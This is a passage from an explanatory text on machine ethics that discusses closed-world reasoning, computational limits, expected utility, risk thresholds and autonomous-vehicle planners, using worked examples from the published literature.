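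Simulation can replace some of the rules. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, describes a humanoid robot that Vanderelst and Winfield programmed with Asimov's laws. Every few seconds, the robot runs a model of itself and its surroundings to predict the result of its current plan, and it changes its goals if that result would break a law. M1 could use a similar model with reasonable physics to predict that it is about to hit a tower, or that one tower will fall on another, without a separate rule for each arrangement. It could not predict anything about a tower missing from the model.

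The stored facts can also be wrong because the robot believed a lie. In Briggs's next version, the robot accepts whatever the operator says, so the operator tells it that its sensor is faulty and the red tower is really green. An improved robot trusts its own sensors, so the operator instead tells it that the owner has given him the tower. A third robot stops believing anyone who has given it an unethical order. The operator can't fool this robot, but it also won't believe an honest user who mixed up the towers and tries to explain the mistake.

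### A worker in one of two tunnels

Suppose a program at a waterworks can keep floodwater out of a town by sending it down tunnel A or tunnel B. It may flood a tunnel only if nobody is inside. A worker radios that he is in one of the two, but the signal fails before he says which. The program stores the fact that A or B is occupied. It can't prove that A is occupied or that B is, so under the closed-world assumption it treats both as empty. That contradicts the radio message, just as the same assumption contradicted Carl and Dora's torn allergy label.

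In ordinary logic, any statement follows from a contradiction, so the program could prove both that it may flood tunnel A and that it may not. A program that checks one tunnel at a time may never detect the contradiction. It searches for a proof that somebody is in A, finds none, and opens the gate.

Answer set programming, which Icard and colleagues used for Pablo's lies, represents the two possibilities separately. *Answer Set Programming A Primer* (2009) describes answer sets as the "intended models" of a program, and here there are two, one with A occupied and one with B occupied. Under cautious inference, the program accepts only what holds in every answer set. "A or B is occupied" holds in both, but neither "A is empty" nor "B is empty" does, so the program floods neither tunnel.

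This removes the contradiction, but part of the closed-world assumption remains. An answer set contains no more than the rules and facts require, so neither of the two answer sets has people in both tunnels. Suppose a camera now shows somebody in A. That fact makes the "or" true, so the only answer set left has nobody in B, and the program floods B. If the person on camera is a colleague of the man with the radio, the man with the radio may be in B and drown. Michael Gelfond pointed out in the 1990s that most ways of handling "or" in databases still assumed some form of closed world.

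The program would have done better with a way to record that a tunnel is empty. Gelfond and Lifschitz (1991), in *Classical Negation in Logic Programs and Disjunctive Databases*, added explicit negation to logic programs so that they could deal with incomplete information. A programmer can then choose between two rules:

```
flood(T) :- tunnel(T), not occupied(T).
flood(T) :- tunnel(T), -occupied(T).
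```

The first rule uses negation as failure and allows flooding if the program has no proof that anybody is in the tunnel. The second allows it only if the program can derive that nobody is. Under the second rule, somebody has to check B before it can be flooded, even if somebody has been seen in A. Requiring this proof would also have protected Ben. But people have to supply the negative facts, and until they do, the rule does not allow flooding and the water goes into the town.

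Explicit negation would also have saved the red tower, but only by keeping M1 from ever moving. With explicit negation, M1 may move only when it can prove that the move won't knock down somebody else's tower. M1 has no rules about what driving does, so it can't prove this about any move, including going straight.

Another reply is to use a third truth value. In the logic that *Reasoning in Non-Probabilistic Uncertainty* adopts, this value means "currently indeterminate". It marks a stage in a computation that may still end in true or false, rather than a probability. "A is occupied" and "B is occupied" both get this value, so the program no longer declares either tunnel empty. However, an "or" with two indeterminate parts is itself indeterminate in this logic. If the program calculates the truth of "A or B is occupied" from its parts, it loses the information that somebody is in one of the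 tunnels, which cautious inference keeps. A rule that sounds the siren when somebody is in the tunnels then won't fire, even though the worker has just radioed that he is there.

Finally, the engineer can apply the closed-world assumption only to predicates for which the store is complete. The waterworks has full plans, so a tunnel that isn't on them doesn't exist. Everybody signs in at the gate, so anyone missing from the register isn't at work. The program doesn't apply the assumption to where people are. If the register lists one worker and the camera shows him in A, the program can still prove that B is empty, because he can't be in two places at once.

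In logic, one can assume either an open or a closed world and convert the queries to suit, so *Towards A More Reasonable Semantic Web* (2024) treats the choice as a free one that Reiter settled in 1977. At the waterworks, however, the right choice depends on how the data come in. If a contractor uses a side door, the register becomes incomplete and the program does not detect it.

These replies all work with the predicates the program already has. Suppose the worker has come out and a search has found nobody in A, but A contains a pocket of gas that the water will push into a school's basement. The program has no predicate for gas. Its answer sets are all about tunnels and people, so cautious inference does not detect the danger. Without that predicate, nobody can store a negative fact about gas, mark its presence as indeterminate or leave the predicate open. The program floods A whichever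 repair the engineer has chosen.

### Relying on what the designer foresaw

Nallur raises a related objection to HERA, the library that tests actions against formal moral principles. Nallur objects that a person has to build its causal graphs in advance, and the agent cannot change them when it encounters new information or a new environment. Dennis and colleagues' later smart home only partly solves this problem, because its causal equations stay fixed. Nallur makes the same objection to rule-based systems in general, because their designers must choose the rules in advance.

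A robot that could revise its own graph would be an improvement. After one collision, M1 might learn to connect "go straight" with "tower falls", since it already has terms for both. The waterworks program would need a new variable to connect flooding with gas, so adding arrows between its existing variables wouldn't be enough.

In *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*, Scheutz argues that it is practically impossible for even a careful designer to include every relevant fact and effect from the start, because the world is "open", with new entities and events that designers could not have anticipated. In one of his examples, a cat climbs onto a stationary vacuum-cleaning robot. When the robot starts up, the frightened cat jumps off and sprains its ankle. In another, a warehouse robot detects a worker dashing past and stops suddenly to avoid a collision, but this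 safety feature causes one. Neither robot registers that it has caused harm, so neither can learn from it.

Scheutz also shows that simple repairs soon fail. If an action is wrong in some situation, the designer can forbid it. The robot may then do nothing, which can be just as wrong, so the designer forbids inaction as well and tells the robot to choose the best action still allowed. When every action is forbidden, the robot needs some way to rank them, and its ordinary utilities may reflect the energy it takes to carry a wounded person to hospital but not the harm of leaving him. The designer can add moral values to the utilities, but the robot may not know what is at stake for the people involved. Finding out can also be dangerous, as when a military vehicle carrying wounded soldiers puts them at risk by detouring to assess the enemy's strength before deciding on a rescue.

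These cases are hypothetical, as Scheutz says, and we can't tell from them how often such gaps cause serious harm. A vacuum cleaner that injures a cat once in ten years might be acceptable. Scheutz proposes building robots that recognise morally charged situations and weigh explicit principles, norms and values. This should help when principles conflict and the robot can identify what is at stake. It is less clear that it would protect the cat, because a robot with no concept of a frightened animal can't recognise one. Whether a machine can extend its existing concepts to cover such a case is a separate problem.

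### When a complete description is too much to compute

Even a machine with no gaps in its knowledge might be unable to work out what to do. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) begins with an agent that can consult an "oracle", an imaginary device that gives the moral value of any plan in a single step. The agent wants the best plan from n possible actions, using each at most once. If order doesn't matter, there are 2ⁿ − 1 plans to compare. Four actions give 15 plans, or 64 if order matters. With 20 actions, there are about a million unordered plans but 6.6 × 10¹⁸ ordered ones, and comparing those at a billion a second would take about 210 years.

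The calculation assumes that the value of a plan can't be worked out from the values of its parts. If a plan's value is the sum of its actions' values, the agent can ask the oracle about each action separately and keep the ones with positive values, which takes only 20 questions.

Real machines have no oracle, so they must predict consequences themselves. One common tool is a Bayesian network, a graph of variables with probabilities for how each depends on others. Computing exact probabilities in such a network is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that some of those problems cannot be solved quickly (the conjecture that P ≠ NP). The table lists the main results Stenseke collects and what each depends on.

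| Task | Result | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Find the best plan with an oracle | The number of plans grows exponentially, or faster if order matters | Values that don't follow from the parts, and a demand for the very best plan |
| Compute a probability in a Bayesian network | NP-hard, and in general NP-hard even to approximate | Networks of any shape, the worst case, and P ≠ NP if this is to rule out a fast method |
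| Find the best policy when the robot observes only part of its surroundings | No algorithm exists if the future is unlimited. If it is limited, the task is PSPACE-complete, which is probably harder than the hardest problems in NP | An exactly optimal policy and the worst case |

Stenseke's results support the claim that no machine can quickly guarantee the best choice in every problem of these kinds, and that for some problems no machine can guarantee it at all. This is narrower than Stenseke's conclusion that perfect moral machines are impossible. The results have little bearing on a robot with four possible actions or a simple causal model. For example, exact probabilities are easy to compute in a network that forms a single chain. But Stenseke notes that a model simple enough to compute with may misrepresent the world. An engineer who drops variables to make a program faster may drop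 the one for gas.

Following rules can take much less computation than comparing outcomes. Stenseke cites a 2020 finding by Lindner and colleagues that checking a plan against a simple duty-based principle takes time proportional to the size of the problem, while the utilitarian check is PSPACE-complete. But a machine can only apply a rule quickly once it has recognised that the rule applies. M1's rule takes a single look-up, yet M1 fails because it doesn't recognise "go straight" as an order to destroy a tower.

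Englert and colleagues go further and describe a case where the robot has all the relevant information but still cannot always find the right answer. The villain, who now says she has reformed, has written the software for a new railway switch. She hands over the source code and promises that the software always runs quickly. The robot must keep her in custody if any input would make the software send a train towards workers, and release her otherwise. The code determines which choice is right, but no algorithm can choose correctly for every possible program.

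The proof uses Alan Turing's result that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. For any program P and input, one can write switch software that reads a signal of some length n, runs P on that input for n steps, and sends the train towards the workers only if P stops within those steps. This software always finishes quickly, and some signal triggers the harm if, and only if, P eventually stops. A robot that could judge all switch software correctly could therefore solve Turing's problem, which is impossible.

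The argument applies to any robot whose controller is equivalent to an ordinary computer, however fast it is. Englert and colleagues make no claim about whether a human guard could do better. They acknowledge that the result concerns worst cases, which may be rare and artificial. A robot could judge most real switch software correctly and still fail on some program that nobody would write.

One recommendation is that manufacturers supply a computer-checkable proof that their software does what it should. A robot that releases the engineer only if her proof passes will never let through software that breaks its specification, provided that the proof checker is sound. But it will sometimes detain an engineer whose software is safe but comes without a proof. An honest engineer can usually avoid this by writing a program simple enough to prove correct. Somebody still has to write the specification,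 though, and a proof that the switch never sends a train towards workers doesn't rule out dangers the specification omits.

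## How can a machine decide when it knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities?

Suppose the engineers have closed the gaps, so that the machine's model contains every outcome that matters and a probability for each. The standard rule is then the one the hospital robot followed when it chose a drug for Ben, which is to take the action with the highest expected utility:

```
EU(A) = P(O1 | A) × U(O1) + P(O2 | A) × U(O2) + ...
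```

Here O1, O2 and so on are the possible outcomes of action A, P stands for probability and U for utility.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, theorists usually start from conditions on which choices are permissible. One condition, the sure-thing principle, applies when an agent has no influence over whether an event happens. If the agent ought to choose A supposing that the event happens, and ought to choose A supposing that it doesn't, then the agent ought to choose A. If the permissible choices satisfy all the conditions, there is a utility function whose expectation they maximise, and its utilities need not measure health, welfare or lives. This proves only that such a function exists, so somebody still has to write one down for a machine and decide which outcomes get a number.

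### Five people who might escape

The trolley program that Pereira and Saptawijaya wrote treated every death as certain. A later version, described in *Moral Reasoning Under Uncertainty* (Han, Saptawijaya and Pereira, 2012), allows for the chance that the five people on the track help each other off it. Each person gets help with probability 0.6. Those who get help still die with probability 0.4, and the rest certainly die. Each person's chance of death is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.64. The program treats the five deaths as independent, which gives the following probabilities if Hank leaves the switch alone.

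| Deaths | Probability | Contribution to expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6% | 0 |
| 1 | 5.4% | 0.05 |
| 2 | 19.1% | 0.38 |
| 3 | 34.0% | 1.02 |
| 4 | 30.2% | 1.21 |
| 5 | 10.7% | 0.54 |
| Total | 100% | 3.20 |

Throwing the switch kills one man for certain. Leaving it alone kills 3.2 people on average and has a 94% chance of killing more than one. A program that minimised expected deaths would throw the switch.

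Han and colleagues' program does not throw the switch, because it considers only the outcome in which all five people die. It multiplies five deaths by their probability, 0.107, and gets 0.54, which is less than the one death on the side track. It throws the switch only if the probability that all five die is above 1/5, so the outcomes in which two, three or four people die do not affect its decision.

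Han and colleagues then raise the chance that a helped person dies from 0.4 to 0.6. Each person's chance of death becomes 0.76, all five die with probability 0.254, and the program throws the switch. They conclude that a moral decision should depend on how uncertain the relevant factors are. That is true in general, but in this example the decision changes because the program uses the probability that all five die. Expected deaths only rise from 3.2 to 3.8. Even if help always worked, two people would die on average, so throwing the switch would still result in fewer deaths.

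The program's measure also depends on whether the five live or die together. Suppose each still has a 64% chance of dying, but either all five escape or none do. Expected deaths stay at 3.2, but the probability that all five die rises to 64%, so the program now throws the switch.

A second example uses the full expected-utility rule. Ian can push a man off a footbridge. The man has a 70% chance of landing near a switch, where he has an even chance of surviving and turning the trolley onto an empty track. Otherwise he lands on the track and dies, with a 40% chance that his body stops the trolley. If he survives, he has a 1% chance of taking revenge on Ian, which has a utility of −10, twice as bad as five deaths. The published results are −0.757 for pushing and −0.840 for watching, so the program chooses to push. If the chance of revenge is 20%, it chooses to watch instead. Han and colleagues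 remark that a decision-maker's own safety can come before everything else.

Those results are sensitive to a small change in one probability. They match a 50% chance that each person on the track gets help, but the printed program uses 60%. At 60%, pushing scores −0.539 and watching −0.537, so the rule favors watching instead. The rule also favors pushing in a case where, by Han and colleagues' analysis, the principle of double effect forbids it. An engineer who wants the machine to follow such a prohibition can either change the utilities or supplement them.

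### A care robot that leaves its patient

Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2019), in *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability*, argue that changing the utilities isn't enough. They imagine a robot that looks after up to three hospital patients in separate rooms. Travelling drains its battery, and once it starts recharging it can't stop until the battery is full. The robot is with a patient who needs reviving. It has enough power to revive him but not to return to the charging station afterwards, and it expects other emergencies later.

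Suppose, using invented numbers, that a revival is worth 100, an empty battery is worth −20, and a recharged robot would revive 1.5 later patients on average. Staying scores 100 − 20 = 80 and recharging scores 150, so the robot leaves to recharge. Giving revivals a higher value doesn't solve the problem, because it raises both totals. If a revival is worth 1,000, staying scores 980 and recharging scores 1,500.

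Baum and colleagues think that the robot should stay. They expect at least some ethicists to agree, and they offer the others a practical argument that people who saw a robot turn away from a dying patient would not trust it. An engineer could attach a penalty to leaving, since utilities may reflect what the agent does as well as how things turn out, but enough expected revivals would outweigh any finite penalty. A penalty of 200 would keep the robot in the room here, but if it expected three later revivals, leaving would score 300 − 200 = 100 and it would go. A finite penalty therefore does not satisfy Baum and colleagues, who want some behaviour guaranteed in advance.

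They therefore add ranked principles, each of which has a condition and an ordering of the robot's options. The highest-ranked principle whose condition holds removes every option except the ones it puts first. If several principles of equal rank apply, an option has to be permitted by all of them. The robot then uses expected utility to choose among the options that are left. For the care robot, the principles come to this:

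- If the request is urgent, answer it.
- If it isn't urgent, and the battery won't cover both the task and the trip to the charging station, recharge.
- Otherwise, either option is permitted.

With these principles, the robot stays with a patient who needs reviving, whatever the utilities are. But when a patient calls from another room, the robot knows only the probabilities of the possible tasks, from fetching water to reviving somebody. The designers withhold the actual task because patients who could label their own requests might call everything urgent. The principles concern the actual task, in line with the objective "ought", so the robot can't tell which of them applies.

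To avoid this problem, Baum and colleagues have the robot build an argument for each task the call might be about. An argument's strength is the probability of that task multiplied by a weight for the importance of the principle that would apply. The robot adds up the strengths of the arguments for each option, adds the option's expected utility and picks the option with the highest total. It can also store the arguments to explain later what it did.

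We can test this method with the numbers above. Suppose the robot is 99% sure that a call is for a revival and 1% sure that it is for water, and its battery doesn't have enough charge to do either task and return. The urgency principle has a weight of 100 and the battery principle a weight of 5. In each sum, the first number is the strength of the arguments and the second is the expected utility, with water counted as worth nothing.

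| | Revival worth 100 | Revival worth 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | 99 + 79 = 178 | 99 + 970 = 1,069 |
| Recharge | 0.05 + 150 = 150.05 | 0.05 + 1,500 = 1,500.05 |

In the right-hand column, the robot recharges. If it were certain the call was for a revival, it would answer, because no principle would permit recharging in any case it considered possible. Even a 1% doubt brings the original problem back, and the cause is the greater weight given to lives.

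Baum and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives up strong guarantees. Nobody could verify, for example, that the robot will attempt a rescue whenever there is any chance of success. They can guarantee only that at least one principle permits the chosen option in at least one case that might be real. For dangerous systems such as autonomous weapons, they would let the principles override expected utility completely, even if the system sometimes had no permitted option left and stopped.

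They also mention giving a principle infinite weight, so that any chance that it applies is decisive. The care robot would then answer every call until its battery ran out, because any call might be for a revival.

### How much risk of breaking a duty is too much?

Moral philosophers have the same difficulty with absolute duties, such as a duty never to kill an innocent person. If the duty forbids any act that might kill, it forbids driving a friend to the airport. Lee-Stronach calls this the Paralysis Problem in *Morality, Uncertainty*, because nearly everything people do has some chance of violating some duty. But a duty that forbids only acts certain to kill almost never applies.

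A natural compromise is to use a threshold. Han and colleagues use two thresholds in a program that simulates a jury deciding whether Ian pushed somebody deliberately. It convicts if the probability that he did is above 95%, acquits if it is below 60%, and otherwise returns no verdict. However, it's hard to say why a limit should be 5% rather than 4% or 6%.

Expected utility can supply a probability threshold for acting. The robot treating Ben switched drugs at a 2% chance of allergy because it assigned a loss of 20 to needless caution and 980 to a severe reaction, and 20 / (20 + 980) is 2%. *Ethics2vec* (Bontempi, 2025) works in the other direction, inferring the relative losses from the machine's behaviour. Suppose a car brakes whenever the chance that a shape ahead is a pedestrian reaches 5%. If its designer was minimising expected loss, the designer treated hitting a pedestrian as 19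 times as bad as stopping for nothing. The paper shows how a user could estimate such a ratio from the car's error rates without seeing its code, and tests the method on 20 simulated agents. But someone who believes in absolute duties can't set a threshold this way, because expected utility allows enough convenience to outweigh a death.

A threshold can also permit each of two acts but forbid doing both. *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith, 2006) describes two skiers on separate paths, each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save either group is to shoot the skier endangering it. In the example, it is right to shoot a skier who is doing this deliberately and absolutely forbidden to shoot one who doesn't realise what he is doing. Suppose each skier has an independent 4% chance of being innocent, and shooting is forbidden when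 the chance of killing an innocent person is above 5%. Each shot is then permitted, but shooting both skiers is forbidden because the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.96² = 7.84%.

Applying the limit to each act separately would forbid a marksman to fire one bullet that could hit both skiers but allow him to fire a separate bullet at each, and the number of bullets can't matter that much.

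Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, apply the limit separately to each person who might be wronged. Each skier can object only to the risk that he is shot while innocent. That risk is 4% for each, so shooting both is permitted however many bullets it takes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two objections. The first is that the same puzzle arises when several small risks fall on one person. The second, from the philosopher Michael Huemer, is that the rule favors acts that spread risk thinly over many people. It would permit an act that exposes 1,000 people to a 4% risk of death each, which kills 40 on average, and forbid one that exposes a single person to 6%.

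Lee-Stronach proves that this problem affects any rule that judges an act by its own risks alone, without considering the alternatives. Such a rule can't meet four conditions at once: give a verdict on every act, permit some risks, forbid some acts that aren't certain to violate a duty, and treat morally equivalent acts alike. The conditions conflict because permitted risks can always add up to the equivalent of a forbidden one. He proposes letting the verdict depend on what else the agent could do, for instance by forbidding an act when a less wrongful one is available.

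In its simplest form, that means minimising the chance of violating the duty and considering everything else only to break ties. If letting people die doesn't violate the duty, this rule forbids the marksman to shoot a skier who has a one-in-a-million chance of being innocent, even to save a city. In 2018 Lee-Stronach proposed combining a ranking of this kind with a policy of ignoring very small probabilities. That avoids the extreme verdict, but someone still has to decide which probabilities are small enough to ignore.

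Another approach keeps expected utility but caps the value of saving lives. In the encyclopedia's example, saving any number of people is worth at most 100, and killing an innocent person is worth −1,000. No number of lives saved can then justify certainly killing an innocent person, but a large enough number can justify a risk of up to 10%. For the skiers, suppose saving n people is worth 100 × n / (n + 10), so that saving ten is worth 50 and saving twenty is worth about 67. Shooting one skier carries an expected loss of 0.04 × 1,000 = 40, for a total of 10. Shooting both carries an expected loss of 80, for a total of about −13. The marksman should therefore shoot one skier and let the other avalanche happen. The number of bullets no longer affects the decision, but the second group dies because he has already saved the first.

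Accumulated risk is a more serious problem for machines than for marksmen, because machines make the same kind of decision more often. A robot that accepts a 0.1% risk of killing somebody in each of 1,000 independent decisions has a 63% chance of killing at least one person.

### Sharing out risk on the road

Autonomous vehicles have to deal with all of this in ordinary traffic. A car that avoided every risk of collision would never move, which engineers call the freezing robot problem. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) presents a planner that accepts some risk and is designed to distribute it fairly. At each time step, the planner generates many possible paths, estimates the risk each path poses to every road user, sorts the paths by whether they are acceptable, and follows the one with the lowest value on its cost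 function.

The risk to a road user is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. The probability comes from a neural network that predicts where others will go. The harm, on a scale from 0 to 1, comes from a formula fitted to American crash data, with separate versions for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists:

```
harm = 1 / (1 + exp(c0 − c1 × Δv − c_area))
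```

The c terms are constants from the data, and one of them depends on the area of impact. Δv measures how much the collision changes a road user's speed, and it depends on both parties' speeds and masses and the angle of collision. If a 1,500 kg car hits a stationary 75 kg pedestrian at 10 m/s, Δv is about 9.5 m/s for the pedestrian and 0.5 m/s for the car. The formula leaves out age, sex and other personal characteristics.

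To compare paths, the planner calculates a risk cost from four principles:

```
cost = wB × (average risk)
     + wE × (average difference in risk between road users)
     + wM × (greatest possible harm)^γ
     − wB × (discount for responsibility)
```

The first term is utilitarian and the second favours equality. The third gives priority to the worst-off, following the philosopher John Rawls. It does not depend on how likely the harm is, although the exponent γ can shrink it. The fourth gives less weight to risks to people who created the danger, for example by breaking traffic rules. In normal driving, the planner also adds costs for delay and discomfort.

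The next table shows how the first two terms interact when a car passes a cyclist. The risks are invented and given in millionths. The other terms are the same for all three paths.

| Path | Risk to car | Risk to cyclist | Average | Difference | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass close | 1 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Leave more room | 4 | 3 | 3.5 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Swerve late | 4 | 5 | 4.5 | 1 | 5.5 |

If the planner considered only average harm, it would pass close to the cyclist. When it weights its criteria equally, as Geisslinger and colleagues did in their tests, it leaves more room, which seems fair to the cyclist. But if there is no space for that path, it chooses to swerve late rather than pass close, which endangers the people in the car without making the cyclist safer. Philosophers call this levelling down, and a lower weight on equality would prevent it here.

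Geisslinger and colleagues want the planner never to gain by endangering somebody who broke the rules. But their printed formula divides the risks by the number of road users without also dividing the discounts for responsibility. With four road users and a responsibility of 0.5, a higher risk to the offender would reduce the combined cost from the risks and discounts. This is presumably a slip, and their simulations left out the responsibility term because the simulated traffic doesn't react to the car.

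The fifth principle is a maximum acceptable risk. The planner may follow a path above the limit only if there is no path below it, so the car always has a path it can take. For instance, a car stuck behind cyclists won't overtake if doing so would exceed the limit, because it can stay behind them. However, the limit applies to each plan separately, and the car makes a new plan at every time step. Like the marksman, it can stay below the limit every time and still build up a large risk over a journey.

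Geisslinger and colleagues compared their planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios with a selfish planner, which considers only the risk to the car, and a standard one, which ignores risk. They looked at the 100 highest risks for each group of road users, since most of the others were close to zero. Compared with the selfish planner, theirs lowered the risk to others, especially pedestrians and cyclists, and left the risk to the car about the same. The simulated accidents mostly followed this pattern, but harm to pedestrians and cyclists was similar under the two planners. There were few accidents, so there isn't much evidence yet on whether the method protects these two groups. Geisslinger and colleagues leave the choice of weights and risk limit to public agreement and to future studies of what users prefer.

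*Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) uses the same harm formula and the first three principles to train a driving program by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards. The program earns rewards for progress and smooth driving, and must keep its expected total risk below a limit. That total covers a whole drive, with later risks counting for less, so the limit addresses accumulated risk better than a limit on each plan. However, the limit applies to the average over many drives, so a single drive can exceed it. Because dangerous moments are rare in traffic data, the training method replays them more often so that the program learns from them.

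Li and Okhrin report that their program reduced risk more than the comparison methods and still drove well in simulations built from real traffic recordings. They assume that the car perceives its surroundings correctly. They also take the paths of pedestrians and cyclists from the recordings and add random noise instead of predicting the paths, which makes the people most at risk easier to anticipate than on a real street.

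In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) object that Geisslinger's planner estimates everyone's risk from the car's information alone. A car overtaking through another driver's blind spot may have enough information to establish that the manoeuvre is safe, while the other driver does not know what the car will do next. Tolksdorf and colleagues' planner therefore calculates each collision risk twice, once with the car's uncertainty about the other road user and once with an estimate of that road user's uncertainty about the car. It can minimise the first figure, the second, or their average.

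In tests across 683 scenarios, minimising the average instead of only the car's own figure cut the risk cost for other road users by 8.4% to 22.3% and raised the car's by 7.5% to 8.7%. Considering only the others gave the worst total, because it put so much risk on the car. In one merging scenario, the car accelerated into a narrow gap when other drivers could predict it well, and slowed down to wait for a larger gap when they couldn't.

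These percentages measure the quantity the planner was minimising, not injuries. The other road users followed fixed paths whatever the car did. Tolksdorf and colleagues set those road users' uncertainty about the car by hand, because models for estimating it are still at an early stage. A high figure for another driver may also reflect alarm more than danger if the car has information showing that its path is clear. Sparing people alarm is a good reason to drive considerately, but because the planner adds the two figures together, the percentages don't show how much of the reduction is in actual collisions.

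## What if the outcomes share no common scale or moral theories disagree?

The planners for self-driving cars can add up risks because their designers measure every injury on one scale from 0 to 1. Other moral choices involve goods that nobody knows how to convert into each other, such as one student's exam result and other students' privacy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists such incommensurable goods as one of four major challenges to expected utility theory. Moral theories are similarly hard to combine because a utilitarian calculation produces a number, while a strict duty may produce only "permitted" or "forbidden".

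### Looking back from each possible ending

In *Hypothetical Retrospection* (2007), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposes a way to compare actions without a common scale. The decision-maker imagines looking back from one possible future and asks whether her decision was morally acceptable given what she knew when she made it. She repeats this for the other possible futures and chooses an action that is acceptable from all of them.

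*Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2023) introduces the method with one of Hansson's examples. An agent can have an apple or toss a coin. Heads wins a holiday in Hawaii and tails wins nothing. If he tosses and wins, he has nothing to reproach himself with. If he tosses and loses, he has the worst outcome, but he can still defend the decision, because he gave up an apple for a good chance of something far better. If he takes the apple, he has to admit that he passed up that chance. Tossing is the only choice he can defend whatever the outcome, so he should toss. He can reach this conclusion without measuring the apple and the holiday on a common scale.

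Kolker and colleagues call the judgement against the apple "negative retrospection", meaning that the decision was flawed given what the agent knew at the time. Regret, by contrast, can depend on later information. In Hansson's example, someone declines to invest in a risky company that then makes its shareholders rich. She may regret declining and still think, correctly, that she decided well. Similarly, a factory owner who installs an expensive fire alarm can defend the purchase even if there is never a fire.

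Hansson complains that people stop defending expected utility once something goes wrong. After a serious accident, companies seldom say that it was an acceptable part of maximising total utility. He still accepts expected utility for some decisions. If compulsory seat belts would reduce annual road deaths from 400 to 300, and the aim is to reduce deaths, the averages are a strong argument for requiring them, because chance largely evens out over so many accidents, which it doesn't do in a single rare decision.

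Looking back from one possible outcome also lets us see who exposed whom to the risk, which we can't see from the total risks and benefits. Hansson thinks everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, though other considerations can override it. For example, it is acceptable for people to drive near each other because each accepts some risk in a system that benefits them all.

Nobody can examine every future, so for each action, Hansson recommends looking for the future in which it would be hardest to defend. The futures should also be comparable. For example, someone choosing between €10,000 next month and a lottery ticket that pays out in a year should look back on both options from a year ahead, when the lottery result is known. If no action is acceptable in every future, Hansson's rule is to compare the strongest objections to each action and choose the action whose strongest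 objection is least serious.

One might object that the imaginary journey is unnecessary, since the agent uses only the knowledge and values he already has. Hansson replies that imagining hindsight makes people take the possibilities more seriously. That is plausible for people, but a program treats a listed outcome the same way however one describes it. For machines, the method has to be justified by the procedure it provides and the explanations that come with it, which is how Kolker and colleagues defend it.

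### Arguments that attack each other

In Kolker and colleagues' program, each action has a set of branches. A branch is a sequence of events, each with a probability, that makes particular statements true or false. The engineer can group utilities into classes, so that any gain or loss in a higher class outweighs everything in the lower ones. The holiday would go in a higher class than the apple. The engineer can also represent duties by listing forbidden states, such as a breach of data protection law.

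The program generates an argument for every branch, which states that the action was acceptable although it led to this result. It then compares the arguments for different actions. Suppose branch 1 follows from action A and branch 2 from action B. The argument for branch 1 attacks the argument for branch 2 if the answer to both of these critical questions is yes:

- Did branch 2 violate a moral principle that branch 1 did not?
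- Was action B more likely than action A to violate it?

For utility, the questions are whether branch 1 turned out better and whether action A had at least as high an expected utility. The second question distinguishes negative retrospection from bad luck. When the coin lands tails, the apple would have been better, but the toss had the higher expected utility, so the attack fails. The program chooses an action whose arguments are all unattacked. If there is none, it chooses the action with the highest "acceptability", which is the sum of the probabilities of its unattacked branches.

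Kolker and colleagues tested the program on an automated university library. A student logs on to revise the night before a test, and the system recognises that all the other students have borrowed the same book. It can recommend the book, which uses their data without their consent, or ignore it. If it recommends the book, the student reads it with probability 0.6. The chance of passing is 0.7 if the student reads the book and 0.3 otherwise, so a recommendation raises it from 0.3 to 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54. There is also a 0.05 chance that the other students find out that their data was used.

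| What matters | Expected utility of recommending | Expected utility of ignoring | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing (+1) | 0.54 | 0.30 | Recommend |
| Passing (+1), others finding out (−1) | 0.49 | 0.30 | Recommend |
| Passing (+1), others finding out (−5) | 0.29 | 0.30 | Ignore |
| Others finding out, in a higher class than passing | No single figure | No single figure | Ignore |
| Passing (+1), with misuse of data forbidden | 0.54 | 0.30 | Ignore |

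In the first three rows, the program chooses the action with the higher expected utility, as it always will when there is only one theory and one class of utilities. Any attack on the action with the best prospects then fails the second question, so retrospection can explain the choice but can't change it.

The fourth row does differ from ordinary expected utility, but it makes a 5% chance of discovery outweigh any improvement in the student's chances, and a one-in-a-million chance would do the same. Kolker and colleagues recognise this problem in their own program, which would give up a lifetime's supply of apples for a minute chance of going to Hawaii when the holiday is in a higher class. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the general difficulty that tiny probabilities of very high stakes can dominate moral decisions.

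In the last row, every branch of "recommend" is open to attack because it breaks the law, so the action's acceptability is 0. "Ignore" is open to attack only if the student fails, which has a probability of 0.7, so its acceptability is 0.3 and it is the preferred action.

Adding up probabilities in this way departs from Hansson's rule for dilemmas, and the difference can be serious. Suppose a delivery robot can take a short cut that saves a minute but has a 40% chance of killing a pedestrian. The engineer has given a utility only to the time saved and listed killing as a forbidden state. The long route is certain to be slower, so its acceptability is 0. The short cut is open to attack only in the 40% of cases where somebody dies, so its acceptability is 0.6, and the robot takes it. Hansson's rule would choose the long route, because killing somebody to save a minute is much harder to defend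 than arriving a minute late. The engineer could prevent this error by also giving deaths a large negative utility, but the sum itself does not reflect how bad each violation is.

The procedure does produce explanations that people can follow. Someone who complains that the library should have protected the other students' data can see which principle the program applied and which probabilities it compared. By contrast, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, note that an agent trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback can justify a decision only by saying that it maximised the reward.

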